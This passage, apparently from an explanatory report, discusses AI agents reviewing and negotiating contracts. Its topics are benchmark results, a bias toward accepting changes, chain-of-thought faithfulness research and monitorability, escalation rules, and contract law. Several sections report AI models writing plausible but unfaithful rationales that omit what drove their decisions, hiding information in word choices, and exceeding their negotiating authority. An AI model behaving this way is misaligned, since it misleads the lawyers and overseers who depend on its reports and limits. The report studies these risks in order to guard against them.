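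The models also edited less precisely than the attorneys. The attorneys' average edit was 101 characters long, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. Longer edits make a redline harder to review, because the other side has to work out which words in a rewritten paragraph matter.

Agents may do worse in a complete negotiation than these scores suggest, because each turn in the benchmark starts from a draft by attorneys, so a bad concession on one turn doesn't affect the next. The benchmark also covers only one type of contract and three fictional deals. And micro1 has an interest in showing that models need more training of the kind it supplies, although it publishes enough detail to make the results useful.

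### The bias towards acceptance

After the other side has proposed changes, some of RedlineBench's criteria require the agent to accept a change, and others require it to push back. micro1 found that every model passed 80–99% of the "accept" criteria but only 6–50% of the "reject" criteria. The gap was largest for Opus 4.8 on the second turn of the must-win deal, where it passed 98% of the "accept" criteria and 6.6% of the "reject" criteria. Its instructions in that deal encouraged agreement, but the gap also appeared in the other two deals, whose instructions did not.

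micro1 suggests that models learn during training to agree with people. They may also just fail to act. An agent that left every change in place would pass the "accept" criteria and fail the "reject" criteria without having agreed to anything. The number of edits fits this explanation. The attorneys made 29.5 changes per task, GPT-5.5 made 27.0, Fable 5 made 21.6, Gemini made 15.1 and Opus 4.8 made 10.8. That is also the order of their overall scores. Four models are too few to settle the question, but the cause affects what a team should try. A firmer instruction might help an agent that gives in too easily, while an agent that overlooks changes may need to go through them one by one and record a decision on each.

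An overall accuracy rate can hide this bias. Suppose suppliers propose 100 changes, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 aren't. An agent that accepts 95% of the good changes and rejects 30% of the bad ones makes 82 correct decisions, but it lets through 14 of the 20 bad changes. Accepting everything would have produced 80 correct decisions. RedlineBench has a similar problem in its category for closing deals, where all four models scored above 80%. micro1 itself warns that these scores mostly reflect the models' tendency to accept.

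The bias toward accepting changes does most harm when the agent has authority to approve, because no lawyer reads the contract before it binds the company. The company is also unlikely to hear about a mistaken acceptance afterwards, because the supplier got what it wanted. Suppliers do complain when an agent rejects a reasonable change, and a person then looks at the clause. A team that judges its agent by the number of complaints would therefore miss the mistaken acceptances. Suppliers who notice that the agent rarely refuses anything could also start asking for more.

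All four models date from the first half of 2026, and the published results don't include any of the models that now lead Harvey's benchmark. Newer models may push back more often. A team that wants to give a newer model approval authority should still measure "accept" and "reject" decisions separately, since good general scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Proofreading before signature

Once both sides agree, someone checks the contract a last time for mistakes introduced during negotiation. Lawyers call this scrubbing. For example, a $200,000-a-year software contract might cap the supplier's liability at "12 months' Fees", as the buyer's playbook requires, but define "Fees" as the $20,000 set-up charge. The buyer could then recover at most $20,000, rather than the $200,000 it expected. An agent that only compares the clause with the playbook would miss the mistake.

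*ContractScrub*, a benchmark from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests whether models can find errors in contracts. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing several categories of error, including misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. The main measure is macro-average recall, which is the share of errors a model finds in each category, averaged with equal weight across categories. Only one model scored above 0.60, so the others missed at least 40% of the errors on this average.

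Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every sentence would get a perfect score. It is still sensible to put recall first for a final check, because a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while an error that nobody finds becomes part of a binding contract. The abstract doesn't name a sponsor or the model that scored above 0.60, and it gives no score for human proofreaders, who also miss errors. Conference papers usually take months to appear, so the results probably predate the models that companies can buy now.

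*Better Call CLAUSE* (2026) supports the finding with a larger set of more than 7,500 altered contracts. The models it tested often missed subtle errors and had even more trouble explaining their legal significance. But an automated process created the alterations, so they may differ from the mistakes people make late in a negotiation.

One possible reason models proofread poorly but do so well on Harvey's individual criteria is that Harvey's instructions often name the thing to look for, such as change-of-control provisions. A proofreader has to notice a problem that nobody has described, much like an agent on the opening turn in RedlineBench. If this is right, a team could get better results by asking for one check at a time, such as listing every defined term and then comparing each use with its definition.

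Ordinary software can also catch some errors without a language model, such as a reference to a section that doesn't exist. It can't easily detect a reference to the wrong section, because that requires reading both clauses and understanding how they fit together. A lawyer should still do this, because most models' recall in ContractScrub was too low to rely on.

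## Does the reasoning an agent shows explain its decision?

Agents still fail most long legal tasks, so a lawyer has to check their work. Vendors present the agent's displayed reasoning as a way to do that faster. An agent that accepts a liability cap might attach this note: "Clause 11.2 limits liability to 24 months' fees. The playbook allows 24 months as a fallback. Accepted." A lawyer can check the note in about a minute. But the note may not explain the decision, because a language model can write a convincing reason for an answer it reached another way.

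### What vendors mean by showing reasoning

A product that "shows its reasoning" may display the clause it relied on, the playbook rule it applied, a written rationale, or the text the model generated before its answer. Some products also give the lawyer a log of the agent's actions.

A quoted clause is the easiest part of an agent's reasoning to verify, since the lawyer only has to find the same words in the contract, but it can mislead by omission. For example, the agent may correctly quote a liability cap from clause 11.2 but leave out clause 11.4, which removes the cap for breaches of confidentiality.

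If an agent cites a playbook rule, the lawyer can check that the rule exists, comes from the current version and covers this type of contract. The agent can still misapply the rule, for instance by using a fallback that the company reserves for smaller deals. It can also cite a rule that permits a clause and omit another that forbids it.

The written rationale connects the clause to the rule in a few sentences. A lawyer can check each factual statement and whether the conclusion follows, but a claim like "24 months is standard in this market" is harder to check because nothing in the file confirms or refutes it. The model writes the rationale for a reader, so it usually sounds sensible even when the decision is wrong.

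The model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it generates before its answer. It can run to thousands of words and may contain doubts missing from the rationale, such as a remark that another clause seems to limit the cap. It helps the lawyer decide where to look, but the lawyer can't tell from the text alone whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

The reasoning shown on screen may also be only a summary of the text the model produced. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, the provider's processed version of that text, and the explanation that reaches the user. Each step can lose information. A summary may drop hesitation and self-correction, which a reviewer would want to see, and make the reasoning look more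 coherent than it was. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries but no raw reasoning, while Anthropic provided the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings. A contract product built on either company's models could summarize the reasoning again, so a buyer should ask which version its lawyers will see.

The action log doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work, provided the software around the model records the log. Suppose the agent reports that the security schedule contains no exceptions to the cap. If the log has no entry for opening or searching the schedule, and nobody pasted its text into the agent's instructions, that statement has no basis. An entry showing that the agent opened the schedule is weaker evidence that the statement has a basis, because an agent can open a file and not use it.

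### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning it convinces its reader, without being faithful to what produced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are often highly plausible but only questionably faithful. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A procurement manager may accept a rationale full of contract terminology that a lawyer would see through.

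A faithful explanation of a bad decision is very useful because it helps the lawyer find the cause. If an agent wrongly accepts a 36-month cap and writes "last year's playbook allows 36 months", the lawyer can see at once that it used the wrong playbook. The same decision is more dangerous if the agent writes "within the permitted fallback range", because the lawyer can't see the mistake from that note.

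*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. For a contract agent, the prompt includes the contract and the playbook, and the answer is the verdict. On one route, the contract and playbook shape the reasoning text, which then determines the verdict. On the other, something in the prompt determines the verdict directly, and the reasoning text has little effect. The same text could appear in both cases, so a researcher has to change the text or the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

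*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then generate a justification for it. It may need the extra computation from generating text, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in word choices that a human reader wouldn't notice. No single test detects all three.

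In contract review, the most likely problem is a justification written after the decision. Many clause checks are short enough that a model may not need written reasoning to do them. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. The questions came from fields such as maths, coding and puzzles, so the figure may not carry over to contracts. But a lawyer can compare a 24-month cap with a 24-month limit in a few seconds, and a model could plausibly do the same without its written reasoning affecting the result.

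### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they introduce one and check whether the model's reasoning text mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning text doesn't mention the hint, the text has very probably left out something that changed the decision.

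Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, adding cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models followed the cues without mentioning them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. That same year, Lanham and colleagues interfered with the reasoning itself. They asked for the answer without the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, and replaced it with meaningless filler, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake, it probably didn't depend on that step. The effect of these changes varied a great deal from task to task.

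Most of those studies predate models trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign that an explanation is complete.

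Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, doing so 35.5% of the time. Similarly, a contract agent that can see the company's last deal with the same supplier might accept a 36-month cap because the company did so last year, but leave that reason out of its written rationale.

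These percentages depend on how researchers identify acknowledgements. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The wide spread between models is therefore more informative than any one model's exact score.

A second paper, Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compares the reasoning text with the answer a user would see. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning text mentioned the hint. Both the reasoning and the answer mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. Models again differed widely, with the hint appearing only in the reasoning in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

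The written rationale in a contract product corresponds to the visible answer in Young's study, so a lawyer who reads only the rationale could miss an influence mentioned only in the full reasoning text. But Young's measure is crude. It counts keywords such as "professor" or "metadata", and a long reasoning text is more likely to contain one than a short answer, so some of the gap may come from length alone.

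Hint experiments look for what an explanation omits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's next decision. They showed a second model, the predictor, one decision by the model under test and asked it to predict the decision on a similar case. The predictor tried this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

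(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation scores 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. A model's account of its own decision therefore seems to contain some information that an outsider couldn't guess.

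But Mayne and colleagues classed 5–15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men, even though the same principle should have led it to let the car continue. The cases were yes-or-no questions about matters such as patients, employees and moral dilemmas, so the rates for contract decisions could be higher or lower.

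Even a faithful explanation helps only if its reader can find the mistakes in it. Li and colleagues had three AI judges assess analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the judges' labels exactly matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have matched in 53%. Across three models' analyses, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. A vendor that uses a second AI model to review the agent's reasoning should therefore show how many planted errors the second model catches.

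### What developers report about reasoning text

AI developers have begun to publish measurements of how well a person or another model can use a model's reasoning text to spot bad behaviour. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results, but they measure faithfulness differently, so a buyer can't use the figures to choose between their models.

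OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but describes the reasoning as still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning, though its more powerful models score better. Argon and a later Astra model both rank fairly high on Harvey's benchmark, so a legal team that picks an agent for its results may get reasoning text that is harder to use.

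These findings mostly concern a different risk from the one in contract review. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction nobody gives a contract agent. The findings are a reason not to treat the reasoning text as a complete record, but they don't show that Astra conceals why it accepted a clause.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more practical problems and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute found that Astra reasons in a compressed style. Its testers could generally follow the reasoning, but it contained more unclear phrases than that of earlier models. Summaries of the reasoning were also missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. If that happens with contracts too, a lawyer could be left without a summary on the longest agreements, where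 it would save the most time. A buyer can check this by running a 60-page contract through the product.

The institute also estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even if Astra's true figure is half as high, a model can now do more of its work without producing any text for a lawyer to read.

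### Citations that are accurate but incomplete

A citation seems to avoid these problems because the lawyer can look it up. Ordinary software can do the first check. It can search the contract for the quoted words, confirm the clause number, and do the same with the playbook entry, allowing for line breaks and scanning errors. This catches invented quotations and quotations from an earlier draft.

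*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 413 questions about US law and applies a strict version of this rule. An answer passes only if it meets every grading criterion and every cited link leads to the authority the agent named. In 4.3% of runs, the agent met all the criteria but failed because a link was invalid or led to something else. The best of the 13 models was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. The leader on Vals AI's live leaderboard for the same test has since reached 55.77%.

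A contract team can adopt the same rule and fail any decision that rests on a misquoted clause, even if the verdict is right. A reviewer who can't rely on the references has to search the contract again, so the agent's explanation saves no time. That is a reason to apply the rule even when the only fault is a wrong clause number, though it may seem harsh.

A real source can also fail to support the point it is cited for, which Thomson Reuters calls misattribution. An agent reviewing a contract might write "liability is capped at 24 months' fees, without exceptions (clause 11.2)". The quotation is accurate, but clause 11.2 can't show that other clauses contain no exceptions. To support that claim, the agent would have to list where it looked, and the lawyer could check the list against the action log.

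Even when a quotation fully supports an agent's verdict, the agent may not have relied on it. An agent could accept a 24-month cap because such caps were common in its training data, and then find a playbook entry to cite. The entry allows 24 months, so the lawyer sees nothing wrong. The mistake appears only after the company lowers its limit to 18 months and the agent keeps accepting 24.

Drozdov and colleagues' results suggest this could easily happen. When they took away the search tools and allowed a single response, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of fully correct answers fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, but it still earned 63.0% of the partial credit, compared with 85.4% with the tools. Much of a good answer can evidently come from what the model learned in training. If the model then finds a suitable source and adds a link, the citation looks the same as one to a source it had read first and relied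 on.

### What the action log can add

On Harvey's benchmark, agents that checked and revised their drafts tended to get better results. Grupen and colleagues sorted the steps in the agents' logs into six actions: reading a document, searching the files, running code, writing, validating a draft and editing it afterwards. Agents that revised their work after checking it had an all-pass rate 1.5 points higher on average. The rate was 0.8 points higher for agents that checked after drafting, whether or not they changed anything, and 1.2 points lower for agents that skipped later checking and revision.

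A difference of 1.5 points is large on a test where the best model scored 7.1%, but it is only a correlation. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected itself the most and also scored highest, so the difference may partly reflect that model's greater ability. Easier tasks may also leave an agent more room to revise. To find out whether checking causes the improvement, Harvey would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a required check.

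A long log isn't evidence that an agent worked carefully. On Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues found that models that took more steps or made more tool calls weren't reliably more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11.7 turns per question and scored highest, while Kimi K2.6 averaged nearly 100 turns and was fully correct on 15.5% of questions.

So a lawyer should use the log to answer narrow questions. In the liability example, these include whether the agent opened the current playbook, whether it read the confidentiality clause before it wrote "no exceptions", and whether it changed the draft after its own check found a problem. An entry called "validate" shows only that some check ran, so the lawyer would have to open it to see whether the check covered exceptions to the cap.

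### Is a checkable justification enough?

One objection is that lawyers aren't expected to show what actually caused their decisions, so agents shouldn't be either. A lawyer may accept a 24-month cap because it is late on a Friday, then cite the playbook when a colleague asks. People don't have full access to the causes of their own decisions either. On this view, contract review needs a justification that a second person can check, and it doesn't matter how the agent came up with it, just as a mathematical proof is valid regardless of how its author thought of it.

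When a person makes the final decision, Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend that the person treat the model's explanation as an argument to evaluate. The explanation can reveal assumptions and alternatives even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. This is largely right for a lawyer who reads the contract before anything goes to the supplier. If clause 11.2 sets the cap at 24 months, the playbook allows 24 months and the lawyer has looked for exceptions, the agent's decision to accept the clause is sound, whatever led to it. A separate problem is that lawyers may stop looking for exceptions once they have a persuasive note in front of them.

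Unlike a proof, which states everything it relies on, an agent's justification can leave out clauses that affect the verdict. If the agent missed clause 11.4, for example, every statement in its justification could be correct and the verdict still wrong.

The objection is weakest when the agent acts before anyone reads its work. The team is then relying on explanations of past decisions to predict future ones. It has read explanations for, say, 50 decisions, found them sensible, and expects the agent to decide the next 500 the same way. That expectation is reasonable only if the stated reasons drive the decisions. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures would have passed as a justification for its first choice, but anyone using that principle to predict its second choice would have been wrong.

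Correcting an agent also depends on faithful explanations. If the agent accepts too many 24-month caps and cites the playbook each time, changing the playbook won't help if the agent was actually following its general idea of market practice. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

The comparison with lawyers also leaves out that teams trust a colleague because of her record on similar contracts, and hardly at all because of how well she describes her thinking. If she has a lapse one Friday, it affects a contract or two, whereas an agent with the same flaw could repeat it in every agreement it handles. An agent needs its own record, and a team can build part of it by changing the agent's inputs and observing its decisions.

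### Tests that change one thing

*Position* (2026) describes a way to check an agent's reasoning text without trusting it. The tester changes the factor described as decisive in the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. A legal team can do this with copies of its own contracts and needs no access to the model's internals.

Suppose the agent has accepted the 24-month cap in clause 11.2 and cited the playbook's 24-month limit. The explanation predicts what should happen in each of these tests:

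| Change to the test copy | Expected if the stated reason is the real one | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap in clause 11.2 from 24 to 36 months | The agent stops accepting and escalates, because the playbook doesn't cover 36 months | It still accepts the cap |
| Leave the contract alone and lower the playbook's limit from 24 to 18 months | The agent stops accepting the 24-month cap | It still accepts and cites the playbook |
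| Delete clause 11.2 | The agent reports that it found no cap and escalates to the general counsel | It still reports a 24-month cap |
| Set the cap at 36 months and add a note that the sales director wants a signature by Friday | The agent escalates, as it did without the note | It accepts the cap and doesn't mention the note |

The second test is the best way to catch an agent that follows market practice and cites the playbook afterwards. The contract is identical in both versions, so an agent that applies the playbook has to change its verdict. The fourth test works like the planted hints in Young's experiments. It needs a cap the agent should escalate, because a push towards acceptance can't change the verdict on a clause the agent already accepts. Such a push matters more for contract agents than other irrelevant facts a tester might add, since the models in RedlineBench were much better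 at accepting changes than at rejecting them.

Testers should investigate a warning sign before blaming the explanation. If the agent still reports a 24-month cap after the tester has deleted clause 11.2, the order form may repeat the figure. In that case, the citation was incomplete, but the agent didn't make up the cap. The tester should change every mention of a term together. Otherwise, the test copy will contradict itself, and an agent that escalates it may be right to do so.

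Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind work well on language models, partly because results vary between runs and a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change an answer. Testers can manage the first problem by running each version several times. Suppose an agent ignores the cap and accepts 80% of contracts at random. In a single pair of runs, it would have a 16% chance of accepting the 24-month version and rejecting the 36-month version, and so would appear to have taken the cap into account. With ten runs of each version, it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting the 36-month version two times or fewer. To manage the second problem, testers can add a control copy that rewords clause 11.2 without changing its meaning, and check that the verdict stays the same.

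Each run should start in a fresh session, so that the agent can't see its earlier verdicts. Most tests should change one thing, but some should change two. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier research for varying a single factor at a time, because decisions often depend on combinations. For liability clauses, the obvious combination is a cap that falls from 24 to 12 months but no longer covers breaches of confidentiality. An agent that looks only at the number would treat this as an improvement. Mayne and colleagues also took their altered cases from real data instead of inventing them. A legal team can do the same by pairing past contracts that differ in only one or two terms.

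Passing these tests on liability caps doesn't show that an agent will pass them on indemnities or data protection terms. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar tests, which changed or blanked out the words a model's explanation had cited. The results depended heavily on the model and the task. A team therefore has to repeat the tests for each type of decision it wants to delegate, starting with those where a wrong acceptance would do the most harm.

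## Which decisions should go to a lawyer however sure the agent is?

Some decisions should go to a lawyer even if the agent is certain. For example, an agent may pass every test of its reasoning on a liability cap of 36 months' fees: it reads the clause correctly, cites the current playbook and changes its verdict whenever the cap changes. It still has no right to accept the cap if nobody at the company has decided that 36 months is acceptable. A lawyer should make decisions that the playbook doesn't cover, that could cost more than the company has agreed to risk without asking, or that need a lawyer's professional judgement. Conflicting instructions should also go to a lawyer, because the agent has no way to determine which one the company would rather break.

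### Lack of authority and doubt

An agent should escalate when it lacks the authority to decide, and also when it has the authority but can't tell what the right answer is. Suppose an agent may accept caps of up to 24 months' fees. If clause 11.2 plainly sets the cap at 36 months' fees, the agent should escalate because the cap is over its limit. If the clause says 24 months but the contract defines "fees" in two ways, the number is within the agent's authority, but it should still escalate because it can't work out how much money is at stake.

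A rule such as "escalate below 90% confidence" may catch unclear clauses, if the agent's stated confidence is at all reliable. But some clear clauses also need a lawyer. If a 36-month cap should go to a lawyer, the agent should escalate it even when it is 99% sure that the cap is 36 months. A product that escalates only on low confidence could let that contract through.

When the agent lacks the authority to accept a term, only someone with the power to take on the risk, such as the general counsel, can decide. When the agent is unsure what a term means, the question should go to whoever knows the answer, which for the definition of "fees" may be the manager who ordered the software. If the agent keeps escalating 36-month caps, the company may want to change its limit, whereas repeated questions about "fees" suggest that the template is badly drafted.

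Distinguishing unclear contracts from those outside the agent's limits doesn't help when the agent misses something. If it overlooks the confidentiality exception in clause 11.4, it will treat the contract as both clear and within its limits, even if the team has banned it in writing from accepting uncapped liability. The team should therefore delegate a type of clause only after testing whether the agent finds the exceptions to it.

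### Turning a playbook into an authority table

A playbook states what the company wants but often omits who may settle for less, because the lawyers who use it already know. Someone has to write that down for an agent. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) is the law firm Foley's account of a discussion among general counsel. It recommends that every agent have a defined scope of authority, a named human owner, a list of the systems it may use and a clear point at which it must stop and escalate. It also advises companies to delegate to an agent as rigorously as they delegate signature authority to a person.

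For the buyer of the $200,000-a-year software, the entries on liability might look like this:

| What the agent finds | What the agent does | Who decides beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of 12 months' fees with no exceptions | Accepts | Nobody, since this is the preferred position |
| A cap above 12 and up to 24 months' fees, with no exceptions | Negotiates: proposes 12 months, then may accept up to 24 months or $400,000, whichever is lower | General counsel |
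| A right for the supplier to change the cap by updating its website | Rejects and restores the playbook's wording | Contracts lawyer, if the supplier insists |
| A cap above 24 months' fees, no cap, or any exception to the cap | Escalates | General counsel |
| A type of clause that the playbook doesn't mention | Escalates | Contracts lawyer |
| Two instructions that conflict, such as a playbook limit and a manager's email | Escalates | Contracts lawyer |
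| A reference to a document that nobody attached | Asks the supplier for it and accepts nothing until it arrives | Contracts lawyer, if the supplier doesn't send it |
| Fees above $200,000 a year | Escalates the whole contract | General counsel |

A working table would list people by name instead of job title, each with a deputy, because an escalation addressed to "Legal" can sit in a shared inbox for a week. Refusing a clause is also risky because the company can lose the deal, so the agent may refuse the website clause once, and a lawyer takes over if the supplier insists.

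The limit on liability caps needs to be set in dollars as well as in months of fees, because 24 months' fees come to $100,000 on a $50,000-a-year contract and $2 million on a $1 million-a-year one. A dollar limit still covers only one contract at a time. An agent that accepts a $400,000 cap in each of 50 contracts exposes the company to as much as $20 million without exceeding its authority. Fifty suppliers are unlikely to claim at once, but a general counsel would probably want to know about the total before it reached $20 million, so the table could also include a monthly limit on the total across contracts.

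Concessions within a single contract can add up in the same way. A supplier might win the fallback position on liability, payment and termination, each of which the playbook allows, and end up with a contract that no lawyer at the company would have signed. A crude but workable rule is to escalate any draft with more than two fallbacks.

The team also has to decide where to enforce the limits. It's easiest to put them in the agent's written instructions, but a model may not follow them. Sorell, Kelsall and Liakata's *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026) argues that the training of general-purpose models hasn't prioritised keeping to rules while performing a task. Ordinary software can enforce some limits from outside the agent. If the agent has no access to the signature system, it can't sign anything, whatever it concludes about the cap. The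 purchasing system can supply the annual fee and block contracts above $200,000. A limit on the cap is harder to enforce this way, because the software needs the cap figure, which usually comes from the agent.

### What an escalation note should contain

A good escalation note puts one question to one person and supplies what she needs to answer it. For the 36-month cap it might read:

> The general counsel needs to decide by Thursday whether we may accept a liability cap of 36 months' fees ($600,000), which the supplier proposes in clause 11.2 of its second draft. Version 7 of the playbook allows at most 24 months ($400,000), so the agent has no authority to accept. Clause 11.4 also removes the cap for breaches of confidentiality. The agent has read the main agreement and the order form, but the supplier hasn't sent the security schedule. We offered 24 months on Monday and the supplier refused.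 The agent has sent nothing since. We could hold at 24 months, accept 36 months if the supplier deletes clause 11.4, or accept both clauses.

The general counsel can answer this in a few minutes. A real note should also quote the two clauses in full, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's paraphrase. She can see from the reason for escalating that she only has to decide whether to give permission, and from the list of documents where there could still be an exception. She also knows from the note that the agent has sent nothing since Monday, so the decision is still open.

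An agent can add a recommendation, but it should label it as such and put it after the facts. Otherwise the lawyer reads the clause already knowing which answer would let the work continue.

Each note should cover a decision the recipient can make. If a contract raises a liability question for the general counsel and a billing question for the software manager, the agent should write two notes. It should also hold back the rest of the redline if the answers could affect it. For example, a buyer that has already conceded on payment terms has less to trade for a lower cap.

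### How Harvey tests whether an agent knows its limits

Negotiation benchmarks have mostly not tested whether agents stay within their authority. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that they report how often an agent reaches agreement and how much value it gains, although an agent could close every deal while exceeding its authority and revealing its principal's secrets. The paper's own benchmark has 1,764 paired scenarios in which the agent's mandate can change during the talks, but its examples are consumer matters such as refunds and medical bills.

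Harvey's test is closer to an in-house team's work. *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. The agent gets the contract as it stands at one point in a negotiation, the playbook, and background scattered across emails, earlier drafts and memos. The agent also gets a short instruction on what to produce next, such as a response to the other side's redline.

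In their worked example, the two sides have already exchanged several drafts of a master services agreement, which sets the general terms for all the work a supplier will do. The other side now wants larger refunds for poor service, a right to end the contract after a single bad month, uncapped liability for some claims, a 50% fee for early termination and a switch to Delaware law, among other changes. The agent has to sort these changes into four groups:

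- It should accept points on which the parties have already converged, such as the general cap on indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses). To see this, it has to read the earlier drafts and the emails that record concessions.
- It should keep negotiating points within its authority, such as the size of the service refunds.
- It should reject new demands that are clearly unacceptable, such as termination after one bad month.
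- It should escalate points that remain in heavy dispute, such as governing law.

The agent then writes a redline for the other side and an internal list that marks each issue as closed, unresolved or in need of escalation. Requiring both is a good idea because a reviewer can check whether they contradict each other. An agent might list governing law for escalation but still accept Delaware law in the redline, and a company that read only the list would think the agent had left the decision to a lawyer.

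Grupen and colleagues escalate governing law because it causes friction, which is slightly different from a lack of authority. Two parties can agree at once on something that neither negotiator has the authority to approve. If the supplier suggests uncapped liability for confidentiality breaches and the buyer's business team doesn't object, there is no friction, but the general counsel still has to decide. The playbooks in Harvey's tasks include escalation requirements, so the benchmark can cover such cases. A team that borrows the format should include some test cases where the parties readily agree to a term the agent has no authority to accept.

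Harvey grades these tasks on the all-pass standard, so an agent that misses one required escalation fails the whole task. That is appropriately strict, but the score doesn't show which kind of mistake caused the failure. An agent that concedes the governing law fails just as one that escalates everything correctly but misses one edit to the refunds does. To decide how much authority to give an agent, a team would also want to know how often it decided something it should have escalated, and how often it escalated something it could have decided.

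Few results are available so far. Harvey tested its own model, Tenet, on 50 contracting tasks that it had kept out of training. Tenet is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Harvey reports that Tenet passed 20% more of the tasks than Kimi K3 did, a gain of 2 percentage points, which works out to pass rates of about 12% for Tenet and 10% for Kimi K3. On 50 tasks, 2 points is a single task, so the improvement could easily be luck. Harvey also claims that Tenet performed better on these tasks than any other model. If so, the leading agent fails nearly nine in ten. Harvey ran all the tests itself, and there was no public leaderboard at the time.

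The tasks are also easier than real delegation because the instruction points the agent towards the next step. Grupen and colleagues say future versions should make the agent work out for itself whether to negotiate, escalate or walk away. As in RedlineBench, the agent also never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier concessions.

### When does an agent's agreement bind the company?

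A company needs these limits because the supplier usually can't see them. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects customer support agents to offer concessions beyond their authority, and a contract agent could do the same on a liability clause. The company would then have to argue that there is no contract, or that it can escape one.

In most negotiations, the parties don't intend to be bound until they sign, so an agent's email accepting a 24-month cap in a draft is an awkward concession but doesn't create a contract. The risk of creating one is much greater if the agent accepts a final offer in words that sound like agreement, or sends the document through the signature system.

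Machines can make contracts under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same rule, that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A company therefore can't escape a contract merely because no employee read the clause. Under the Act, the necessary intention comes from the way the company programmed and used the machine. But section 14 doesn't make every automated acceptance binding. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and under the Act the law of mistake governs most errors by the machine itself.

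UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who used the system to take it. This applies even if the outcome is unexpected. Under an optional exception in article 8, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

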